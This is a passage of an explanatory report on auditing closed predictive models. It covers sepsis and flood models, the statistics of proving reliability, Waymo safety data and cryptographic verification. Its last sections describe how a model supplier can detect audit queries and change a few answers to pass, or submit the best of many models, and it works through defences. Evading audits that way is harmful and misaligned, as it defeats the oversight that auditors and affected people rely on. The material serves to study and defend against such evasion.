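
They also mention a shortage of observations for some hazards. Turbulence is a likely example. An airfield can measure fog all day, but turbulence over an ocean usually goes unrecorded unless an aircraft flies through it. Pilots avoid areas where forecasters predict turbulence, so there may be no observation to confirm a correct warning. An auditor who treated the lack of reports as evidence of smooth air would count many good warnings as false alarms.

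### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, had a closed model that estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, although Epic had published little about how well it worked. Outsiders tested it through its results.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers needed only the scores and the patients' outcomes, so they could test the model without knowing how it worked.

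Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of guesswork. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who do not. Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

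The gap between Epic's figures and the study's results may come partly from different definitions of sepsis and different patients. Epic objected that the study had left out the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. These explanations would not have helped a hospital that had relied on Epic's figures, because the number of cases the model misses there depends on that hospital's patients and settings.

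A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggested that even 0.62 or 0.63 overstated the model's accuracy. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.62 when the study included predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the study excluded them. The model had apparently been relying on signs of that suspicion, such as the tests and drugs doctors ordered. An outside audit therefore has to check whether predictions come before the people using them suspect the problem.

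Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The 2021 figures therefore describe the earlier model. If each hospital trains its own version, the versions will differ, so a good result at one hospital is limited evidence that the model works well at another.

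### Why a good record can mislead

Dangerous failures are rare, so a record may contain none. Each of the railway's models would miss a flood about once every 50 years, and a model ten times worse would miss one every five years, so two years without a miss would hardly distinguish them. Errors in predicted water levels give the railway more evidence, although accuracy in ordinary floods doesn't guarantee accuracy in the worst ones.

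Averages can hide a serious local failure. Suppose a new model reduces errors by 10% over 99.5% of the globe but doubles them in the other 0.5%, where the cyclones are. Its average error is then

0.995 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 2 ≈ 0.906

of the old one, an apparent improvement of more than 9%. Chalumeau and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 had almost the same CRPS worldwide, but GenCast was clearly better around cyclones. Even there, the CRPS hid the fact that GenCast underestimated the strongest winds by more at short and intermediate range.

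An auditor should score a flood model on every day, not only the days when it flooded, because a model that predicted a flood every day would have a perfect record on those days. The auditor should report the results separately for each place, season and level of predicted risk. Each group then contains fewer outcomes, so the results are less certain.

Updates can make a model's record obsolete. The first version of AIFS ENS ran for just over ten months, so most of the results above describe a model that ECMWF no longer runs. A model's record can also lose value when a different system changes. ECMWF explained that it had to replace AIFS ENS on the same day it upgraded its physics-based system, because the old version of AIFS ENS performed worse when it started from the upgraded system's data.

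One remedy is to run the new version on past weather. The test is fair only for dates outside the model's training data, which for the second version of AIFS ENS means 2025 onwards. Anyone can run this test on AIFS ENS because its parameters are public. For the railway's closed model, the supplier would have to run the test or keep both versions available, and the railway could require this in its contract.

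Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and misses another 50 who develop it. Its true sensitivity is 50%. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the flagged patients, the hospital will record 30 correct warnings and 50 missed cases, and the measured sensitivity will be only 37.5%. If the hospital later retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to rate patients like those 20 as low risk.

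A railway can score its flood models on water levels even when it acts on their warnings, because slowing a train doesn't affect the river. But if a warning leads staff to clear a blocked drain and the track stays dry, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records unless somebody logs the work.

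## How much safety testing and service history can prove

A long enough record without failures can support a claim about reliability, but for the strictest safety targets, it would have to be longer than the working life of any machine.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose the railway wants to show that its in-house model misses no more than one flood in 1,000. A model that missed exactly that share would detect each flood with probability 0.999, so it would get through n floods without a miss with probability 0.999ⁿ. The railway needs enough floods to make a clean record unlikely for a model this bad. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, then

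0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small failure rate p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The general rule is therefore

failure-free demands (or hours) needed ≈ 3 ÷ target failure rate

At 20 floods a year, a clean record over 3,000 floods would take 150 years. It would provide 95% confidence, which means that a model worse than the target would produce such a record at most 5% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence would take 4,600 floods. Neither percentage is the probability that the model meets the target, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

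*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies the rule to the safety integrity levels. The table uses the most lenient rate in each level's band and adds aviation's target for catastrophic failures.

| Target | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
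| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that an annex to IEC 61508 specifies ten times as much service history at each level, which corresponds to the strict end of each band. Running many machines at once shortens the wait, but 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would still take 1,000 years to reach 3 billion hours.

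The test also fails many good models. A model that misses one flood in 10,000 is ten times better than the railway requires, but it has a 26% chance of missing at least one flood in 3,000. After one miss, the railway would need about 4,740 floods in total, or 237 years, to make the same claim. If engineers changed the model because of the miss, they would normally have to start counting again, because it would be a new version.

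### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 examined whether another method could replace safety tests that would take too long to run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the system failed at exactly that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

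Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how much the rate has fallen as programmers removed faults. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

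They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. A flood model is fairly similar, since a computer can replay a day of weather in moments. But the railway has only 20 real floods a year to replay, and if it simulates more, the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

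Voting among programs doesn't avoid the problem either. Its failure rate depends on how often the programs fail together, and Butler and Finelli point out that measuring this takes as long as testing the whole system to its target. For the railway, showing that the vote misses only 3 floods in a million would take a million floods, or 50,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting belief with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time T without failing, they derived

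chance of surviving a further time t = T ÷ (T + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half. To have even odds that it will survive a billion hours, an observer must first see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

An observer who starts with good evidence can do better, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual sources of such evidence are too weak. Suppose a company's development method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets. If nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. Mathematical proofs help,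 but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

Combining such evidence with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In one example, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but engineers can test it for only 1,000 hours. The test adds so little confidence that they must essentially believe the million-hour figure before they start.

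Later writers often cited the 1993 papers for a fixed limit on the reliability that can be proved, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Systems range from nuclear protection software that can be a few lines long to the huge software networks used in air traffic control. They accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment works and can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

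### Bishop's reply

Aircraft software performs far better than tests can demonstrate. Realistic testing can establish a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour at best. Bishop (2013) calculates in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that if 100 critical systems on every airliner failed catastrophically at that rate, 50 million flight hours a year would produce 500,000 fatal accidents. The actual number was about 40 a year from all causes.

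Bishop argues that a system can be safe even if its software is not ultra-reliable. Backup systems and pilots prevent most software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers can remove a fault once it has shown itself. If each failure leads to a successful repair with probability r, a fault causes 1/r failures on average before it is gone. The expected number of accidents over the life of a fleet is then at most

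number of dangerous faults × chance that a failure causes an accident ÷ r

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a repair. The expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. These totals don't depend on the failure rate, so they hold even if tests underestimated it, as long as the operator grounds the fleet during each repair attempt.

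If the fleet keeps flying while each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop divides this by 16 million operating hours to get 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But his assumptions about sales and use give about 8 million hours over five years, so the rate should be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. That is still much lower than the 10⁻⁷ he calculates for backups alone.

Bishop called the argument potentially controversial, and regulators did not accept it at the time. The argument relies on the average risk over the fleet's life, but the first passengers may face a higher risk. He suggested using it as a backup in case a claim that the software has no dangerous faults is wrong.

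The argument is probably weaker for a closed flood model, because the railway can notice a missed flood but only the supplier can repair the model. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, but retraining a model can change its predictions for every kind of storm. The other half of his argument applies more directly, because the model doesn't have to be as reliable when monitors and fallbacks stop a wrong prediction from causing an accident.

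### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a strong claim needs strong starting beliefs, so assessors may be tempted to assume more than the evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) limits this danger by having the assessor state only a few beliefs that evidence can justify. Many complete sets of starting beliefs are compatible with those few, and CBI finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

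Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Their example has these inputs:

- **Claim:** the car causes no more deaths per mile than American human drivers did in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.
- **Engineering goal:** the car is 100 times safer than that.
- **Prior confidence:** before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets the goal, perhaps because engineers have verified its simpler safety systems.
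- **Best possible rate:** no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.
- **Required confidence:** after road testing, the claim must be at least 95% probable.

In the worst case that fits these beliefs, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Miles without a death raise the odds because the safer car is more likely to achieve them. The number of miles n has to satisfy

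9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n) = 19

which gives about 69 million miles. The sample-size rule gives 275 million. If the assessor were only 10% sure that the car met the goal, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and the car would need 476 million miles. No amount of driving would support a claim stricter than the goal, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect anything better.

The same calculation can be applied to the railway's target of one miss in 1,000. An auditor who was already 90% sure that a model misses no more than one flood in 100,000 would need to see about 755 floods without a miss, which would take 38 years. An auditor who was only 10% sure would need about 5,200 floods, or 260 years. The auditor would struggle to justify 90% initial confidence in the supplier's closed model.

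An assessment is conservative only for a particular claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that the worst-case beliefs depend on the claim, the statistical model and the observations. An assessor who reuses the worst case from one claim for another may therefore be too optimistic.

### When the operating record lacks detail

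In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when a log records that software failed but not how, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The software was a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. It could fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. A railway log has the same defect if it marks predictions as "wrong" without separating false alarms from missed floods.

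They compared assessors who knew the type of each failure with assessors who didn't. All started out 90% sure that the monitor met a very strict target of about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and needed to reach 95% confidence in a somewhat looser claim. As long as the monitor had no failures, not knowing the failure types made no difference.

Suppose the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. Assessors who didn't know the type of failure could regain 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. Assessors who knew the type, and could justify a minimum rate for each type, would need about 10 trillion. Those who knew the type but could justify a minimum only for both types together could never regain their confidence.

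A sceptic who knows which of the two types a failure belongs to can suppose that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. Even one such failure is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. When the log combines the two types, the sceptic can't make this argument, and a method meant to be cautious gives an optimistic answer. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and use the lowest result.

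The study also tested the common assumption that each decision is independent of the last. When an assessor has some doubt about that assumption, a long run without failures raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it, because conditions may simply have stayed easy. A railway could see the same effect after a decade of mild floods. The study used illustrative targets and did not cover logs with wrong labels, such as a flood that staff recorded as dry track.

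### Driverless cars as a test case

Zhao and colleagues report that RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than human drivers' in 2013. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven just over 20 million miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020.

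By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company's own analysis covers five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study in July 2026.

| Analysis | Miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 270 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries; 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
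| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 841. That implies about 1,030 crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the result still depends on how well Waymo matched its human comparison to the same roads. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) supports the direction of the result, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The 82% and 68% reductions are for different kinds of crash, so they need not match.

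There is much less evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of RAND's threshold. Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common. A car that avoids serious injuries probably avoids deaths as well, but the mileage alone cannot establish its death rate. The 2013 rate is also an average for all American roads, so it is only a rough comparison for cars that drive mostly in cities.

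Waymo's software also changed over those miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the old version's miles count as evidence for a new one. If the old version had driven the 69 million miles that their example required, an assessor who is certain that the new version is at least as safe would need no further miles. An assessor who is 99% sure would need the new version to drive about 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure would need about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor's prior confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

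Waymo's problems with closed roads show why a software update needs its own safety evidence. In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *איבדו שליטה*, and in June the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software change. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, so the injury statistics could not include them.

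Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, with its regulator calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. City miles are weak evidence of freeway safety because higher speeds leave less time to react. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help, but KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) explains that even a short communication delay matters at 70 mph.

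### Software of unknown origin

Engineers often want to reuse software without seeing how its makers developed it. In medicine, they call such software "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, requires the device manufacturer to specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs. If the component's failure could contribute to harm, the manufacturer must also check any list of known faults that the supplier has published for the version being used.

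American nuclear engineers can accept an ordinary commercial product for a safety role through commercial-grade dedication. They identify the characteristics that safety depends on, then verify them with tests, inspections, a review of the supplier's controls or the product's performance record. In both industries, the evidence has to concern the intended use, so a product's popularity is not enough.

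Service history is most useful when one use of the software doesn't affect the next, because engineers can then count each use as a separate trial. Ladkin's example is some nuclear protection systems, which start in a known state, react to a short series of measurements and then reset. An operating system is much harder to assess. Ladkin describes a client who wants to use one for a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 100 million hours without failure, more than three times what the sample-size rule requires. But the software's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up, and the exact sequence of inputs in one run is unlikely ever to recur. He concludes that supporting the claim statistically looks close to infeasible.

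Restricting how software is used in a new application can help keep its inputs within the range that its service history covers. A particular combination of inputs puts some critical programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop performing their normal function. Their service records usually don't cover this mode. If that combination occurs in the new application, the software will fail despite a perfect record, so engineers have to block the combination.

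Extra tests can reveal dependencies that nobody intended. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not rely on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

A "proven in use" claim fails if the new conditions differ from the old ones in a way that matters. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's flight path. Conditions can also change with time. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles leap days. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed on 29 February. Running a million copies for one hour each before then would not have revealed the fault either.

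Daniels and Tudor conclude that many statistical models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. Ladkin accepts such models under strict conditions, including identical patterns of inputs and a complete record of failures. Most of Daniels and Tudor's examples break one of those conditions, so they are stronger evidence that the statistics are hard to use properly than that the statistics are wrong.

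Suppose the supplier of the railway's closed model reports that ten other railways have used it for five years, and that each had 20 floods a year, none of which the model missed. The railway finds that only two of the ten have similar terrain, and that the supplier replaced the model two years ago.

| History that counts | Floods | Miss rate it can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten railways for five years | 1,000 | More than about 1 in 330 |
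| The two similar railways for five years | 200 | More than about 1 in 67 |
| The two similar railways since the update | 80 | More than about 1 in 27 |

Even the full history is not enough to demonstrate the railway's target of one miss in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the other railways recorded every miss. If they noticed only the floods that delayed or damaged a train, the true miss rate could be higher than any figure in the table.

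## Verifying records and computations without disclosing them

A service record depends on the supplier's account of which version of a model ran and what it predicted. The invented railway can't check that account by inspecting the closed model, but the supplier can use cryptography to support parts of the account while keeping the model and its data secret. The table lists four tools, roughly in order of increasing strength and the computation they require.

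| Tool | What the supplier does | What the auditor checks | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Publishes a short code calculated from a file and a secret random number | That the file, when revealed, gives the same code | That nobody can find two files with the same code |
| Digital signature | Signs each message with a secret key | The signature, using the supplier's public key | That nobody else has the secret key |
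| Attested hardware | Runs the program on a chip that issues a signed report of what it loaded | That the report is genuine and names the approved program | The chip's design and its manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Runs the computation and calculates a proof that the result is correct | The proof, usually within seconds | The mathematics, the proof software and the choice of what to prove |

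### Commitments and signatures

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without showing them. Suppose a supplier wants to prove after a storm that it had predicted a flood. Before the storm, it combines the word "flood" with a long random number and publishes the hash of the result. Without the random number, anyone could hash both "flood" and "no flood" and see which one matched. After the storm, the supplier reveals the word and the number, and the auditor recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

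A commitment needs two properties (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). It must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that the supplier can't feasibly find different contents that match the same code.

One code can cover many records. The railway's 200 gauges produce about 7 million readings a year. The gauge agency can hash each reading, hash the results in pairs, and keep pairing until one code remains. These hashes form a Merkle tree. The agency can later show that a reading was in the set by revealing it along with about 23 of the intermediate hashes, since 2²³ is about 8 million.

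A digital signature identifies who made it, which a commitment alone doesn't. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Changing one digit of the message makes the signature invalid. If the agency signs every reading, the railway can show an investigator that a figure came from the agency and that nobody has altered it since. Signing and checking take a small fraction of a second. The agency can still sign a wrong reading by mistake, and anyone who steals the key can sign false ones.

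### Attested hardware

Neither tool shows how the supplier calculated a forecast. Some processors can provide evidence of that by running the program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing the hash. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running whole audits this way, with the model, the test program and the test data inside the protected area, so that outsiders can confirm which test was run on which model.

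The extra time is small. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements on image-recognition networks in which protected programs took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long to run as unprotected ones.

Attested hardware has had security failures, however. A flaw in the chip can expose the secret model and let someone fake the result. The risk is greater in an audit because the supplier under examination often controls the machine.

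### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can convince an auditor that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs or requiring the auditor to trust a chip. The supplier first rewrites the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, then represents the calculation with polynomials and commits to them. The auditor checks the polynomials at random points instead of repeating the calculation.

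A few random checks are enough because two different polynomials have the same value at only a few points, at most three if both are of degree 3. If a supplier falsely claims that two such polynomials are equal, and the auditor tests one of a billion possible points at random, the auditor will miss the false claim with a probability of at most 3 in a billion. Real systems choose from far more points. The supplier also mixes in random numbers so that the auditor learns nothing about the model from the values.

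In practice, the supplier usually derives the test points from a hash of its own commitments, and it can't predict or steer that hash. The auditor then doesn't need to take part while the proof is being made and can check it months later.

Some proof systems need a one-off setup that creates a secret everyone must delete. More than 75 participants contributed to one widely used setup, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that the proof applies to a rounded copy of the model, with relative errors of up to about 0.1%. Errors of that size could change a flood prediction that is very close to the threshold. They also point out that a large quantum computer would break many current proof systems, which matters for a railway that needs its records to stay verifiable for decades. Alternatives that rely only on hashes should remain secure, but their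 proofs are larger and slower to check.

### A private audit from start to finish

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs into a complete audit. In one example, a copyright holder wants to know whether a company trained a flower-recognition model on their picture, but the company wants to keep its 1,020 training images and the model's parameters secret.

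1. The company commits to every training image and publishes the codes in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the images. This prevents the company from planting hidden behaviour by choosing the order itself.
3. The company trains the model. For each training step, it proves that it calculated the model's answers and adjusted the parameters as the training method requires.
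4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final parameters.
5. The copyright holder sends a test that compares their picture with every training image.
6. The company runs the test on the committed images and publishes the result with another proof.
7. The copyright holder checks the proofs, which takes about 10 milliseconds each.

The copyright holder learns the result and the model's architecture, but nothing else about the model or the images. If the company started from a public model that someone else had trained, the audit doesn't cover the images used to train that model.

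The researchers estimated the computing cost of this audit at $108, or about 10 cents an image. Checking whether a film recommender had ranked an item unfairly low cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required. Auditing how a change would affect the recommender's output required training it twice and cost $8,456. Proving a single training step on one image took up to 328 seconds for an image-recognition network.

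The method does not protect against poisoned training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the company prepared them correctly.

### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Most later work proves that a model produced a particular output, which takes much less computation than proving how the company trained it. *ZKTorch* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) report how long such proofs take for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long it would take to prove a model's score on a test that the auditor chooses.

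| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for credit data | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| MobileNet v2, for images | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| GPT-2, for text | 117 million | 599 seconds | *ZKTorch* |
| Four language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Llama 2, for text | 7 billion | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
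| Largest language model tested | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

The researchers used different machines and proved different things, so the rows aren't a ranking. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of a model's main operations, using artificial numbers, rather than timing a complete proof. Their figures also leave out the commitment to the model, which the supplier makes only once and which takes 138–206 seconds for the four smaller models.

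Proving that a model was run correctly still takes far longer than running it. With an earlier system, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (*zkComposer*, 2026) needed 147.7 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, about 1,600 times as long as the run itself. They cut the proving time for VGG16, an image-recognition network, from 67 to 20.6 seconds by splitting proofs into parts and working on them in parallel. Checking a proof took about a millisecond. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still described proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

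*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computation. It commits to a whole run of Llama 2 in 5.8 milliseconds, and the supplier then reveals only the values along one path through the network. These values include some of the model's parameters, so the model doesn't stay completely secret.

Proving how a neural network was trained is still slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs 882 seconds per training step for a network of 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Training is easier to prove for models built from decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves the training of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, in time proportional to the number of trees. A flood model that works from gauge readings could well be tree-based.

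### Suppliers who recognise an audit

A supplier who can tell an auditor's queries from ordinary ones can answer them differently. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software behaved differently during emissions tests. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who sees only final answers may have no way to detect this.

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how few answers a supplier needs to change to pass an audit of whether a model gives favourable answers equally often to two groups. If the audit has 400 queries, split evenly between the groups, changing one answer shifts one group's rate of favourable answers by 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points. The supplier can therefore hide a gap one percentage point above the limit by changing only two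 answers.

The auditor can include some queries whose genuine answers it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the supplier changes m of n answers and the auditor has k known ones, then

chance of catching the supplier = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the supplier fails to recognise a known query. With two changes in 400, five known answers and q = 0.8, the chance is only about 2%.

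Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder by hiding from the supplier which queries the auditor uses. The auditor and supplier agree on a large set of candidate queries, and the supplier answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, which conceals the choice from the supplier. To fetch answer 57, the auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 in position 57 and 0 everywhere else. The supplier multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list without being able to read it. The auditor decrypts the result to get answer 57.

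The researchers calculated what would happen if a supplier tried to hide half of a model's unfairness. These are three of their seven cases, with 50 known answers in each.

| Model predicts | Groups compared | Changes needed: ordinary audit | Changes needed: hidden queries | Chance of detection: ordinary audit | Chance of detection: hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
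| Credit card default | Gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Much of the improvement depends on the supplier wanting a comfortable margin. In the reoffending case, 156 changes remove the whole gap, but a supplier willing to accept roughly even odds of passing would need to change only about 78 of the 2,778 candidate answers. That is the same share as 39 of the 1,389 in the ordinary audit, so the known answers would be no more likely to expose the supplier. However, it would fail the audit about half the time, whereas in an ordinary audit it could be sure of meeting the limit.

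Retrieval is fast, especially from a small table. With a 128-kibibyte table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds, so 400 would take less than half a second. With an 8-gibibyte table, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds and transferred 2.4 mebibytes of data. These figures exclude setup and the work of answering every candidate query.

The same arithmetic applies to missed floods. If a model missed three of 1,000 past floods, its supplier could reach the railway's target of one in 1,000 by changing two answers. Hiding the queries would do little to prevent this, because the supplier could look up which past storms caused floods and answer "flood" for all of them. The railway would do better to score forecasts that the supplier signed before each storm.

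A supplier can also cheat without changing any answers, by training many models and submitting the one that looks best in the audit. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that even retraining the chosen model from the same code and data would not reveal this. It suggests that suppliers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that auditors with access to the code and data can check whether they did so. Luck and colleagues found that a certified model can still fail on fresh data, so the supplier should also commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test data.

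### What the railway can prove about its closed model

When the railway slowed trains at Mill Bridge, it had only the supplier's word that the closed model's forecast came from the approved version, 7.2. With these tools, an investigator could check:

1. When the railway approves version 7.2, the supplier commits to the model, and the railway keeps the code with its safety case.
2. The gauge agency signs the river level at 02:00.
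3. The supplier signs its forecast together with the commitments to the model and to the input, which includes the signed river level.
4. If someone later questions the forecast, the supplier proves that the committed model produces "flood" from the committed input.

The trains don't have to wait for the proof, because the supplier can produce it afterwards. If the model makes 19,200 forecasts a day, one for each gauge reading, and each proof takes 7.8 seconds, proving them all would take about 42 hours of computing a day, which would require two machines.

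The auditor could instead pick 300 forecasts at random after the supplier has signed them all. If the supplier had used an unapproved model for 1% of forecasts, this sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the supplier had done this for only one forecast, the sample would have less than a 2% chance of including it, so the railway should also request proofs for every forecast connected with an incident.

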